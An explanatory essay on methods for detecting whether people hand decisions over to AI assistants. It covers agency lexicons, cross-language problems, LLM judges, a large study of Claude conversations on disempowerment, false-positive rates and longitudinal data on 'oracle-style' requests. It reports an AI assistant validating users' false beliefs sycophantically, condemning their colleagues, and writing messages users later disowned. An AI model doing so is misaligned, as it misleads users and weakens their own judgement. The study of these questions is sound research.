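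Newer tools score whole passages instead of looking up verbs. BERTAgent, which Nikadon and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the language model RoBERTa. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) reports that its developers trained it on examples generated from existing dictionaries of agency and had a panel of experts validate it. The paper also reports that BERTAgent outperforms earlier tools at identifying how much agency a text expresses.

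BERTAgent defines agency as the capacity to pursue goals and to plan and carry out what they require. "I followed Claude's plan to the letter and had a new job in six weeks" expresses a lot of agency in this sense, but the speaker also adopted an AI's plan. BERTAgent could score that sentence correctly by its own definition and still be useless for identifying who made the decision. It might be more helpful for distinguishing people who defer and then act energetically from people who have become entirely passive.

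### Languages that leave the decider out

All these methods are harder to apply in languages where speakers routinely omit the subject. In Spanish, "I decided to leave" is normally "decidí irme", and the ending of "decidí" shows that the speaker is the subject. A program that counted "yo" ("I") would miss this sentence, while one that read verb endings would catch it. But reading verb endings would not work for every language. Russian past-tense verbs show gender and number but not person, so "reshil uyti" can mean that I, you or he decided to leave, and Japanese verbs show none of the three.

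Languages also differ in how readily people describe a decision as something that happened. A Japanese speaker can announce their own resignation with "yameru koto ni natta", roughly "it has come about that I am quitting", and sound modest rather than powerless. Spanish has "se decidió", which works much like "it was decided". A researcher who applied rules designed for English to these sentences would wrongly conclude that many speakers hadn't made their own decisions.

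Park and colleagues give an example in which descriptions of the same event differ only in the verb. In 1952 the British authorities prosecuted the mathematician Alan Turing for being gay, and he underwent hormone injections. The English Wikipedia article said that he "accepted" the injections, while the Spanish article used a word for "chose" and the Russian one a word for "preferred". The English verb suggests that he had little control, and the other two suggest that he decided.

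Translating everything into English first may not help. Park and colleagues found that native speakers' ratings of agency differed from the English ratings of matching verbs for 51% of Russian verbs and 48% of Spanish ones. When they translated whole sentences and applied their English classifier, it scored 0.27 for agency in Spanish and 0.24 in Russian, while classifiers trained in those languages scored 0.44 and 0.50. Translation software also has to supply a subject where English requires one, so for some Japanese sentences it would in effect guess who decided.

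*Framing War Across Languages* (2026) is more encouraging. It used RIVETER, a tool that combines a parser with the verb ratings, to compare translated Wikipedia articles about wars. The researchers also translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that translation would affect every article. Agreement on power and agency did not differ significantly across languages. But Wikipedia articles usually name the people and armies they describe, while people telling a friend about a decision often leave themselves out.

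Comparing each person's messages only with their own earlier messages in the same language avoids many of these difficulties. It does not help with bilingual people who talk about work in one language and family in another, unless the researcher analyses the two languages separately.

### LLM judges and who attributes a mind to whom

An LLM judge can classify sentences that a word list would get wrong. Its instructions could explain that "Claude said to leave, so I did" presents Claude as the decider, that the meaning of "we" depends on earlier messages, and that "it was decided" leaves out who decided. Researchers have used LLM judges to label requests and risks of harm in real chat logs, but a judge that labels who made each decision would need its own instructions and checks against human coders.

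In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues carried out this kind of check for a related task in November 2026. The task was to identify when a message treats someone as having mental states, such as feeling, wanting or judging, and to record who was speaking and whose mind the message was about. Two trained coders labelled 30 messages for each of the four combinations of speaker and target, and the researchers then measured agreement with an LLM judge as a third rater.

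| Who attributes a mind to whom | Example | Coders' alpha | Alpha with the judge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to self | "I'm feeling optimistic!" | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Assistant to self | "I think that's smart" | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| User to assistant | "What do you think?" | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Assistant to user | "It sounds like you have a great plan already" | 0.93 | 0.85 |

These figures are much higher than those for the verb ratings, probably because the coders had detailed rules and could read whole messages. But only six or seven of the 30 user messages attributed a mind to the assistant, so one or two different labels would have changed the result noticeably. To label everything with less computation, Yan and colleagues trained a smaller model on the judge's labels. It found four of the six messages that both coders agreed attributed a mind to the assistant.

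The study gives another reason to distrust word counts. The rate of mental-state words barely distinguished user messages that attributed a mind to the assistant from messages that did not (AUC 0.55). Users mostly attributed a mind to the assistant by asking for its view, which often requires no mental-state word.

Language models played both sides of all 23,400 conversations, with instructions such as "You are outgoing and talkative". The simulated users attributed a mind to the assistant in about 34% of their messages. This figure ranged from 18% to 53% depending on which model played the user, so it is very weak evidence of how often real people do the same. The conversations also began from messages written to test whether assistants encourage intimacy or dependence, and such messages are not typical of how people use AI.

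Attributing a mind to an assistant is also different from deferring to it. Someone can ask "What do you think?" and then reject the answer. The coding rules count "I haven't told anyone this" as treating the assistant as a listener with a mind, although the speaker is not asking for a decision. A bare request for a recommendation does not count, so someone could ask an assistant which job to take and do exactly as it suggested without being coded as attributing a mind to it.

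Yan and colleagues gave their simulated users 13 personalities, one of which was close to deference. Users with this personality trusted AI, took what it said at face value and rarely thought to check. They attributed a mind to the assistant only 0.4 percentage points more often than ordinary simulated users, a difference that was not significant. Users with an anxious need for closeness did so 13.4 points more often. If real people behave similarly, this measure would be better at finding people who want a relationship with an assistant than people who accept whatever it says. Yan and colleagues say they did not test whether attributing a mind is related to taking advice or to dependence.

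Recording directions would still be useful for studying who decides. When Yan and colleagues told the assistant to put the user's comfort and approval first, the share of its messages in which it attributed a mind to itself rose by 15 percentage points, while the users' attributions to it rose by only 1 point. A researcher who combined both sides of the conversation could mistake a change in the assistant's style for a change in the user. Researchers should therefore count "I'd leave if I were you" from the assistant separately from "I'm leaving" from the user.

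Simulated users attributed a mind to themselves in nearly every message, so Yan and colleagues dropped those self-attributions from their main analysis. Real users may say things like "I think" and "I want" just as often, in which case counting them could not show whether someone was gradually handing over their decisions.

### Following one person over time

Even a judge that labelled every sentence correctly could give a misleading picture of change, because people talk about different things at different times. At work, managers and teams make many of the decisions, so people have good reason to say "we decided" or "my boss decided". In their personal lives they more often decide for themselves.

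Suppose someone presents themselves as the decider in 50% of their statements about work decisions and 90% of their statements about personal ones, and these rates never change. In January they talk mostly about moving house, but in June a big work project starts and they talk mostly about that.

| Month | Work statements | Personal statements | Speaker as decider, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 of 10 (50%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
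| June | 15 of 30 (50%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The person talks about both work and personal decisions exactly as they did before, but their overall score falls by 20 percentage points. A researcher could mistake this for a serious loss of control and, if the person had also started using an AI assistant in the spring, could easily blame the assistant.

A change of topic can also hide a real shift. Suppose the person starts with the same figures as in June, but by December is back to making 10 statements about work and 30 about personal matters. The share presenting them as the decider has fallen to 40% for work and 80% for personal matters. The overall score has still risen from 60% to 70% (4 + 24 = 28 of 40), although the person now presents themselves as the decider less often in both areas.

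The usual remedy is to score each topic separately and combine the scores using fixed weights. If work and personal matters each count for half, the combined score is 70% in both January and June, and 60% in December. The adjusted score correctly shows no change in the first half of the year and a fall in the second.

Besides topic, a researcher would have to hold constant things such as audience and conversation length. People may say "I decided" to a friend and "it was decided" to a client, so a change in audience could have the same effect as a change in topic. In the simulations by Yan and colleagues, users' attributions of a mind to the assistant mostly peaked in the second exchange and then declined. Someone who switched from long chats to short ones could therefore seem to regard the assistant differently. Word counts may be especially sensitive to topic. Users in those simulations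 used more mental-state words when they sought personal guidance, even though they attributed a mind to the assistant about as often as in other conversations.

Each adjustment leaves fewer statements to compare. In the January and June example, if the statements are independent, chance alone could easily move the adjusted score by up to about 20 points between the two months. A researcher could pool several months to reduce this noise, but would then detect any change much later. Many people probably mention only two or three decisions a month, and would take more than a year to produce the 40 statements that the example assumes for a single month.

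## Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations

When each person makes too few statements to study, researchers can pool conversations from many people, but they then can't see how any one person changes. Sharma and colleagues did this in January 2026 with a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude held between 12 and 19 December 2025. They later presented the study at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

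### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't. They rated each conversation for three matching kinds of disempowerment potential. Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates them with someone who is deciding whether to quit their job:

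- **Reality distortion potential** is the risk of false beliefs. Claude might mislead the person about how well suited they are to other roles.
- **Value judgement distortion potential** arises when the user leaves it to the AI to say what is right or what matters. The person might begin to weigh job titles and pay above the creative work they actually care about.
- **Action distortion potential** arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. The person might send a cover letter that Claude wrote, which plays up qualifications they aren't sure of and leaves out their real motives.

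Value judgement and action distortion are closest to deference, because the user asks the AI to judge, decide or write for them. Reality distortion is often different, because its most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude agreed with what the user already believed. If a user is convinced that their manager is plotting against them and Claude encourages that belief, they may be badly misled without adopting anyone else's judgement.

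Under the rating criteria, if Claude recommends a job because the user said they value stability, only action distortion potential applies. If it recommends the job because the pay is better, and the user never said that pay mattered, value judgement distortion potential applies too. When a student has Claude write a science essay, the conversation is rated "none" for action distortion potential, but when the essay is about ethics, it is rated "mild", because the criteria are about values rather than learning.

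### What people say at each level

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely but did not count as disempowerment itself. These are authority projection; attachment; reliance and dependency (needing the AI to function); and vulnerability, such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis. All seven scales run from "none" to "severe". Authority projection and reliance are the most useful for detecting deference, because their criteria depend heavily on what users say about the AI and themselves.

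| Level | Authority projection | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| None | Treats the AI as a tool or peer: "I've decided to go with option B instead" | Manages normally without the AI: "This is helpful" |
| Mild | Sometimes defers on a particular subject: "you're the expert on this" | Feels uneasy without it: "I feel weird doing this without you" |
| Moderate | Regularly ranks its judgement higher: "you know better than me" | Has difficulty coping without it: "I can't handle this on my own" |
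| Severe | Treats it as a master, parent or god: "I submit to your wisdom completely" | Cannot function without it: "I can't get through my day without you" |

"You know better than me about nutrition" is an example of mild authority projection because it covers only one subject. A moderate rating normally requires several such remarks.

Authority projection also requires the user to say that the AI ranks above them. Someone who asks for help with twenty decisions and follows every answer, but never says this, should get "none" on that scale. The criteria cover such behaviour under the action distortion scale. Heavy use alone does not count as reliance, which depends mainly on what happens when the AI is unavailable.

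### One conversation, from transcript to statistic

Suppose someone spends an evening asking Claude whether they are wrong to resent their manager, whether to quit, when to tell their team and what to put in the resignation letter. Claude calls the manager toxic, tells them to leave and writes the letter. They reply, "Perfect, I'll send this tomorrow. You know better than me."

1. **Screening.** A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removes conversations that are clearly irrelevant, such as requests to fix computer code, and keeps anything doubtful. It would keep this one. In the study it kept 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample.
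2. **Classification.** A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, acts as an LLM judge and rates the conversation on all seven scales. Action distortion potential would probably be moderate, since the criteria suggest that level for about three or more requests to be told what to do. Authority projection would probably be mild, because the person ranked Claude above themselves only once. When potential is at least moderate, the judge also looks for evidence that it was realised. "I'll send this tomorrow" is only a plan, so the answer would be "unknown".
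3. **Summary.** Claude Opus 4.5 writes a short description of what the user and Claude did.
4. **Clustering.** Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group. This conversation might join a group in which Claude passed judgement on users' colleagues, calling them "manipulative" or "cowards", and some users resigned.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw the statistics and group summaries but not the conversations. The phrases in the summaries are therefore illustrations rather than exact quotations. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that summaries were not always faithful to the conversations, so the phrases are better as examples of how people talk to Claude than as a tested list of warning signs.

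### How often the signs appeared

Severe ratings were rare. The judge found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic's summary gives approximate rates for every level:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
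| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

These rates cannot be added together because one conversation can count in several rows. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, but they expect rates to differ between assistants.

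The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential of at least one kind varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle (the chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%), roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations. Where the judge found action distortion potential, the most common subject was personal relationships, followed by careers. In these conversations, Claude had often written a complete message that the user seemed to send unchanged.

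Authority projection is the closest thing in the study to a verbal sign of deference, and searching for it would miss most of the people who hand over decisions. Sharma and colleagues analysed 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, but only 539 with moderate or severe authority projection. Even if all 539 were also in that first group, the search would find only about 4% of the group. People seem much more willing to ask an AI what to do than to say it knows better than they do.

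### Users who made Claude call them master

Authority projection was the only scale on which severe ratings were more common than moderate ones. This may be because titles such as "Master" are easy to recognise, while a moderate rating requires the judge to detect a pattern across several messages.

Some of the people with these ratings were not deferring. When Sharma and colleagues sorted the 539 conversations by the role the AI played, the most common role was expert, mentor or adviser. The next most common was the reverse of authority projection, in which users made Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Under the criteria, the judge should have rated these cases "none", but it flagged them. A search for words like "master" would also wrongly flag them.

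Other cases are hard to interpret. One group of severe conversations included 15 to 20 in which remarks like "Problem solved, my master" appeared in code or in Claude's replies. Some users were role-playing. The criteria for reality distortion and reliance exclude role-play, but the criteria for authority projection do not. A person who calls Claude "Master" in a game may make all their own decisions outside it.

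### The link with authority projection

Disempowerment potential was generally more common in conversations with higher levels of each amplifying factor. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, signs that disempowerment had actually occurred were more common where authority projection or attachment was stronger. Sharma and colleagues take this as support for using the factors as indicators of higher risk.

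But part of the link is built into the criteria. "I trust your judgment over mine" is an example of authority projection, and "I trust your judgment more than mine" is one of severe value judgement distortion potential. The same judge rated both scales from the same transcript, so one such remark could raise both ratings.

Long conversations could produce a similar effect because they give users more chances to ask what to do and to say that Claude knows best, even if neither leads to the other. The results therefore don't show that people who regard an AI as an authority are more likely to be harmed. A better test would take the authority rating from one set of conversations and measure harm separately, ideally outside the chat.

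### "It wasn't me"

Sharma and colleagues call disempowerment "actualised" when a conversation contains evidence that the potential was realised. They required different evidence for each kind:

| Kind | Evidence required | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user holds a false belief and says, for example, that the conversation convinced them or that they acted on it | 0.048% (about 720) |
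| Action distortion | The user acted because of the AI, and regrets it or says it did not reflect their own judgement | 0.018% (about 270) |
| Value judgement distortion | The user adopted a value from the AI, and later disowns it because of the AI's influence | None found |

In the typical action case, someone sent a partner, relative or ex a message that Claude had drafted, then came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users in the reality cases expressed no regret and went on believing what Claude had confirmed.

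The study was very unlikely to find a value judgement case, because the user would have to adopt a value from Claude, recognise that it was not their own and say so, all in one conversation. Someone who had fully absorbed the AI's values would see them as their own, and under the criteria, a change they were happy with would count as genuine moral learning. Sharma and colleagues do report user ratings for value judgement cases in a separate set of conversations, so the judge apparently flagged some there, but the researchers had found no genuine examples to check it against.

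Expressed regret can also be misleading. The criteria accept "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" as adequate evidence that the AI influenced the action, but a person could say this about an email they had fully agreed with. Suppose two people resign because Claude told them to. One finds a better job and never mentions resigning again, while the other stays unemployed and writes "you made me do stupid things". They deferred equally, but the criteria would capture only the second case.

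"It wasn't me" is a better marker than most, because the speaker disowns the message instead of just complaining about the result. This is close to the definition of unhealthy deference as something a person would reject on reflection. But it can only identify people who have already noticed the problem, so it would miss those who are still deferring happily.

The action category also includes people who regret relying on Claude itself, as in "I keep coming back to you even though I know I shouldn't". Someone who says this dislikes their habit of returning to Claude, but they may have rejected all of its advice.

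### Users liked these conversations

Users can give Claude's replies a thumbs up or down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same criteria to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. About 80% of ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of all three kinds. They found the same pattern across topics.

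Ratings were more mixed for actualised cases. They were above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average for action and value judgement cases. The low ratings are unsurprising, because the evidence for those cases often includes regret, and people who regret following Claude's advice are unlikely to rate it highly.

The high ratings for conversations with disempowerment potential have at least two plausible explanations. Users may have failed to notice that Claude was doing their thinking for them, or they may have wanted a clear answer and benefited from getting one, like the cancer patients who preferred their doctor to decide. We can't tell which, because nobody tracked how these users' decisions turned out. Sharma and colleagues also had no ratings of less directive answers to the same questions, so they couldn't show that users preferred disempowering ones.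 Still, the result is a good reason not to treat satisfaction as evidence that someone's reliance on an assistant is healthy.

### The rise from late 2024 to late 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated. The share of these with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of vulnerability rose the most among the amplifying factors. The researchers applied the same criteria to every month, so a change in definitions does not explain the rise.

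They consider several explanations:

- **Topics.** High-risk topics such as mental health and relationships became more common. This can't be the whole explanation, because rates also rose within those topics.
- **New models.** The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took place over several months rather than all at once.
- **More open users.** People may have become more comfortable telling Claude about their problems and asking it for advice.
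- **Different raters.** The people who submit feedback may have changed, or may have started rating different kinds of conversation.

The last explanation could produce a rise even if nobody's behaviour towards Claude changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 300 are complaints about faulty code and 40 have disempowerment potential. The share with potential is 4%. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and everything else stays the same, that share rises by a quarter, to 5% (40 out of 800).

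Longer conversations might also have contributed. The judge read everything up to the message the user rated, and a longer exchange can contain more of the repeated requests that lead to a moderate rating. Sharma and colleagues think several causes probably combined to produce the trend.

### How well the judge agreed with a person

To test the judge, Sharma and colleagues had one person label 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. The judge matched 260 of them exactly (74%) and was one level off on another 77. It was therefore within one level on 96%, which supports the claim of over 95% agreement.

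Agreement within one level is a loose standard when most ratings are "none". In the December sample, fewer than 1% of conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential. A program that rated every conversation "none" would be within one level of the judge's rating about 99% of the time without detecting anything. It would have done worse on the 50 test conversations, because the researchers included extra ones that seemed severe. But a conversation that is severe on one scale may be "none" on several others, so some of the agreement was probably easy. Cohen's kappa would have corrected for this, but the researchers report only the two percentages.

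An error of one level can also matter a lot. Many of the study's results combine moderate and severe ratings, so a mild conversation that the judge rates as moderate passes the within-one test but still inflates the result. Suppose 2.5% of conversations truly had mild action distortion potential, and the judge rated a fifth of them as moderate. This would add 0.5 percentage points, more than half the rate the study reports for moderate action distortion potential.

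The judge matched the human labels best on authority projection, reliance and attachment. It matched them less well on action distortion potential, the scale closest to handing over a decision. Only one person labelled the conversations, so there is no way to tell how closely two people would have agreed.

Agreement may also be lower in practice than in a test. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools that warn users about manipulation by chatbots, tested nine classifiers on a sample and chose the best, which was right 92% of the time. During the study itself, agreement was closer to 80%. Sharma and colleagues compared only two models before choosing Claude Opus 4.5, so luck is less likely to have inflated its score, but their test conversations came from the feedback data rather than from ordinary use.

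The screening step probably had a smaller effect. In a check on 5,000 rated conversations, it removed about 12% of those that the full judge classified as having moderate or severe potential. That would make the study's rates slightly too low.

The judge may also respond to politeness more than to influence. Its criteria treat "you might consider" as milder than "you need to", although a user could follow either without thinking. A similar problem arose when the researchers used an LLM judge to grade replies to invented conversations. In one, a parent asked whether to give in to a toddler's tantrum about the television. Both replies said to keep it off, and a parent who wanted to be told what to do could have deferred just as much to either. The judge counted only the blunter reply as disempowering, because the other had added that the parent knew their child best. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge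 that some of this judge's decisions depended on such additions.

### When true cases are rare

Some readers of the study suspected that, with rates this low, most of the flagged conversations could be false positives. An example shows why this worry is reasonable. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations truly involves unhealthy deference, and that a detector flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of the others (its specificity).

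In a million conversations there are 1,000 true cases, and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. The share of flagged conversations that are true cases is:

900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

About eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms, although the detector is right about 99% of the time. Someone who took the number of flags as the number of cases would also overestimate the problem about elevenfold. Most of the improvement has to come from specificity:

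| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The judge in the Claude study found severe reality distortion potential in only 0.076% of conversations. Even if all of those ratings were wrong, its specificity for severe ratings would be about 99.92%, so its actual specificity was at least about that high. But nearly all of the severe ratings could still be right, or nearly all of them wrong. A test on 50 conversations is far too small to show which is true. The study's confidence intervals don't help either, because they reflect which conversations happened to be sampled and not the judge's errors.

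The most direct check would be for people to read a few hundred flagged conversations and count the true cases. Privacy rules prevented this for the December sample, but researchers could do it with conversations that users have agreed to share. For actualised cases, Sharma and colleagues checked only a handful of examples from the feedback data and adjusted the judge's instructions until its answers matched their own. They argue that a judge prone to false alarms would have made many obvious mistakes during this search. This is somewhat reassuring, but a judge will naturally do well on examples used to adjust it.

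A detector is much more useful where true cases are common. If 8% of conversations about relationships were true cases, about 89% of the conversations flagged by the same detector with 99% specificity would be true cases. It would therefore make sense to search for unhealthy deference in personal conversations first, and to report the accuracy of the flags separately for each topic.

### One conversation is not a person

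Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone was becoming more deferential. A user who writes "you know better than me" in December may have written it every week for a year, or may never write it again. For the same reason, they may also have missed actualised cases, because people who act on advice and regret it may say so in a new chat or to a friend.

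The ratings can also depend on how people divide up their chats. If someone asks Claude ten questions about leaving their job in one long conversation, it could easily be rated moderate for action distortion potential. If they spread the same questions across ten chats over a fortnight, each might be rated "none" or "mild", even though the person relied on Claude just as much. An assistant that gave consistently good advice could gradually weaken a person's habit of deciding for themselves without any single conversation looking unusual.

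The rates also don't show how many people are affected. Suppose 1,000 people have 100 conversations each, and 76 of those 100,000 conversations have severe reality distortion potential, which is the rate in the study. Those 76 conversations could come from 76 different people (7.6% of users) or all from one person in a crisis.

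## Requests that ask an AI to judge or decide

Cheng and colleagues could follow individuals over time because 52 people donated data from years of chats. The donation tool gave the researchers labels rather than conversations. They also analysed two public collections of chats. The study appeared in September 2026, and the researchers revised some of its conclusions in December.

### Two ways to ask

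An oracle-style request asks an AI to supply the interpretation, judgement, decision or wording on a subjective personal matter. Cheng and colleagues describe four oracle roles that an AI can play. Each has a counterpart in which the AI helps with the same task but leaves the conclusion to the user. Someone who is thinking of quitting their job could ask for any of the eight:

| Task | Oracle role and request | Non-oracle role and request |
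|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Interpreter: "Does my manager's email mean she wants me gone?" | Contextualizer: "What are a few ways to read my manager's email?" |
| Judging | Evaluator: "Would it be wrong to quit mid-project?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see my quitting mid-project?" |
| Choosing | Decision-maker: "Should I quit?" | Strategist: "What are my options if I'm unhappy at work?" |
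| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write my resignation letter." | Editor: "Here's my resignation letter. Make it warmer." |

The decision-maker role is the closest to deference about a decision, and the ghost-writer role is probably the furthest from it. One of the study's examples of ghost-writing is a request for a text telling someone "I can't make it", where the sender has already decided not to go and wants only the wording.

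A ninth label, "not applicable", covers everything else, including factual questions, computer code and fiction. It also covers messages in which people only describe their situation. Someone who described a problem with their manager, hoping for a verdict but not asking for one, would not count as making an oracle-style request, even if they then did whatever the AI recommended.

### How reliable the labels are

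The LLM judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two expert annotators labelled 219 messages, which the researchers had selected to include the rarer roles. The judge agreed with each annotator (kappa 0.67 and 0.71) about as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.67). Higher agreement would be hard to expect, because one message can fit several roles.

Accuracy varied a lot between roles, however. For each oracle role, the annotators checked 30 messages to which the judge had given that label:

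| Judge's label | First annotator agreed | Second annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | 9 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Evaluator | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Decision-maker | 19 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Ghost-writer | 27 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Some of these mistakes do not affect the overall share of oracle-style requests, because the judge confused one oracle role with another. Each annotator considered 94 of the 120 messages (78%) to be some kind of oracle-style request. But the interpreter label is wrong more than half the time. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the judge often applies it because of a message's topic. For example, the judge labelled a question about whether a relationship would get better as a request for interpretation, while both annotators considered it a request for an evaluation.

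The judge has hardly been tested on two of the non-oracle roles because it found so few examples of them. The 219 messages included only three it had labelled contextualizer and six deliberator. This weakens one of the study's most striking results, that over 90% of requests for an interpretation or a judgement were oracle-style in both public collections. The figure was only about 45% for requests to choose an action.

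Ordinary English usage may explain much of the difference. People say "What did he mean by that?" even when they would be happy to hear several possibilities, and hardly anyone asks a friend for "a few ways this text could be interpreted". "What are my options?" sounds much more natural. The 90% figure may therefore reflect how people phrase questions more than how willing they are to let an AI think for them.

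### What the public collections show

The conversations in *WildChat* (2024) came from people who were given free access to two ChatGPT models on the website Hugging Face. Users didn't need an account but had to agree to the release of their conversations. Cheng and colleagues kept the English messages with some personal or subjective element, about 60,000, and the judge assigned one of the eight roles to 18% of them.

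Among those subjective personal questions, the share of oracle-style requests did not change significantly over time. The abstract of the study's first version reported a rise in the public data, but the December version reports one only for the 52 donors. In WildChat, the shares of interpreter and evaluator requests did grow (a correlation with time of 0.55 for each, p = 0.041), while the share of strategist requests shrank (−0.72, p = 0.004).

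The two increases are weak evidence. Judging from the correlations and p-values, the researchers had only about 14 points in time, and they tested eight roles. A standard correction for eight tests would lower the threshold for significance to about 0.006, which only the fall in strategist requests would meet. The rise in interpreter requests was the only one that remained significant as a share of all 60,000 messages, but interpreter is the label the judge gets wrong most often. If the judge applies it to messages because they mention relationships, more talk about relationships could look like more requests for interpretation.

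The overall result also depends on whether the analysis includes ghost-writing and editing. When the researchers left them out, the oracle-style share of subjective personal questions rose significantly (0.69, p = 0.006).

Even a clear rise in WildChat would not show that individual users had changed their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Individuals changed their habits very little. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. They also found that WildChat contains an unusual number of power users and a lot of traffic that looks automated.

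Generalising from any one collection is also risky. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a program to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Even after the researchers matched three of the collections, including WildChat, on topic, purpose and length, the program could tell any two of them apart at least 75% of the time. Adjusting for what people talk about is therefore not enough to make WildChat representative.

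The other public collection is newer but covers only one point in time. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paid 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models about two tasks they chose themselves, for up to ten minutes each. The judge assigned one of the eight roles to 38% of their messages. Men, people aged 34 or under and people who used AI at least weekly made more oracle-style requests than others. The participants knew that researchers would read their messages, so they may have avoided the personal questions where deference would matter most.

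### What changed among 52 donors

The donated histories are better evidence of whether individuals changed. The 52 donors, all in the United States, sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. About 30,600 of these were subjective personal questions. Within each person, the odds that such a question was an oracle-style request rose by a factor of 1.40 a year. Someone who started with 50% oracle-style requests would reach about 58% after one year and 66% after two.

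As a share of all the messages people sent, however, oracle-style requests stayed roughly flat. The table shows the yearly change in odds within each person, with and without requests for writing and editing:

| Oracle-style requests as a share of | All roles | Without writing and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective personal questions | × 1.40 | × 1.58 |
| All messages | × 1.09 (not significant) | × 1.30 |

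An invented example shows how the two results in the first column can both be true. Suppose someone sends 100 messages a month. In the first year, 20 of them are subjective personal questions, and 10 of those are oracle-style. In the second year, 17 are subjective personal questions, and 10 of those are oracle-style. The oracle-style share of personal questions rises from 50% to 59% because the person asks fewer personal questions of other kinds, though they ask the AI to judge or decide as often as before.

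The second column suggests that people also asked the AI to write for them less often, which offset an increase in other oracle-style requests. Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a message about work was a ghost-writing request fell by about a third a year, while the odds that it asked for an evaluation rose by a factor of 1.81. For messages about relationships, the odds of an evaluation request doubled each year. Some of the writing may have moved to email programs with AI built in.

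The most important result for detecting deference may be that, within each person, decision-maker requests did not become significantly more or less common in either area (× 1.10 a year for work and × 0.94 for relationships). When the researchers pooled all the donors' messages, the decision-maker share of subjective personal questions rose over time. But the pool began with 82 messages from three people and ended with 23,714 from all 52, so part of that rise could reflect changes in whose messages were included. The donors seem to have become more inclined to ask an AI whether something was right or reasonable, but the evidence that they increasingly asked it what to do is much weaker.

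This doesn't necessarily conflict with the stable habits that Hicke and Tomlinson found. If the odds grow by a factor of 1.40 a year, someone at 50% would reach only about 54% in six months. The Copilot study also did not measure oracle-style requests.

The donors are also an unusual group. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations, and only 52 of those completed the study. The models also changed along with the users. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely than the older GPT-3.5 to give users a conclusion, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two changes.

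### What donors believed about themselves

Before seeing their results, donors reported which roles they had used AI for and ranked them. They tended to overlook the oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common, the donor ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 48% of the time, compared with 17% for non-oracle roles. Decision-maker was the most common role in the data but fourth in the donors' rankings. Deliberator was second to last in the data but second in the rankings.

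The survey's wording may explain part of this large gap. The survey described the deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment". A donor who often looked up facts before making up their mind could reasonably agree with that, yet the judge would label most factual questions "not applicable". The survey described the decision-maker role more bluntly, as "Decide what I should do", and people may not have realised that asking for an evening plan counted.

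After seeing charts of their own use, 51 of the 52 participants accepted the analysis as accurate and 35 expressed surprise. One felt "a little gross" about having asked the AI what to do more often than they had asked it for help working things out. When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they wanted to make fewer oracle-style requests, 7 wanted to use AI more, and 6 planned no change.

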